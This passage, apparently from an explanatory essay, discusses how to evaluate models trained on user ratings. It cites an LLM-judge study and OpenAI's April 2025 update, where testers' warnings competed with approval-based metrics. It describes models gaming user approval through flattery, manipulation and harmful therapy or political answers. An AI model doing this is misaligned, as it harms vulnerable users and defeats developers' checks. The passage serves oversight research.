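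A more useful check evaluates the trained policy's answers in the situations it was trained for, using a measure of something that users' ratings leave out. Williams and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge could recognise the harmful therapy and political answers in conversations like those used in training, though it was less reliable with the subtler manipulation in other settings. Developers also need to break down the results by type of user, because a problem that affects 2% of people barely changes the average. Even a good check becomes less useful if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it, because this is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers.

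In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers came closest to providing such a check, because they judged the new model's own answers and their verdict had not been part of its reward. But their warning was vague, and OpenAI had to weigh it against two sets of favourable numbers, one of which measured the same kind of user approval that the update had trained the model to win.
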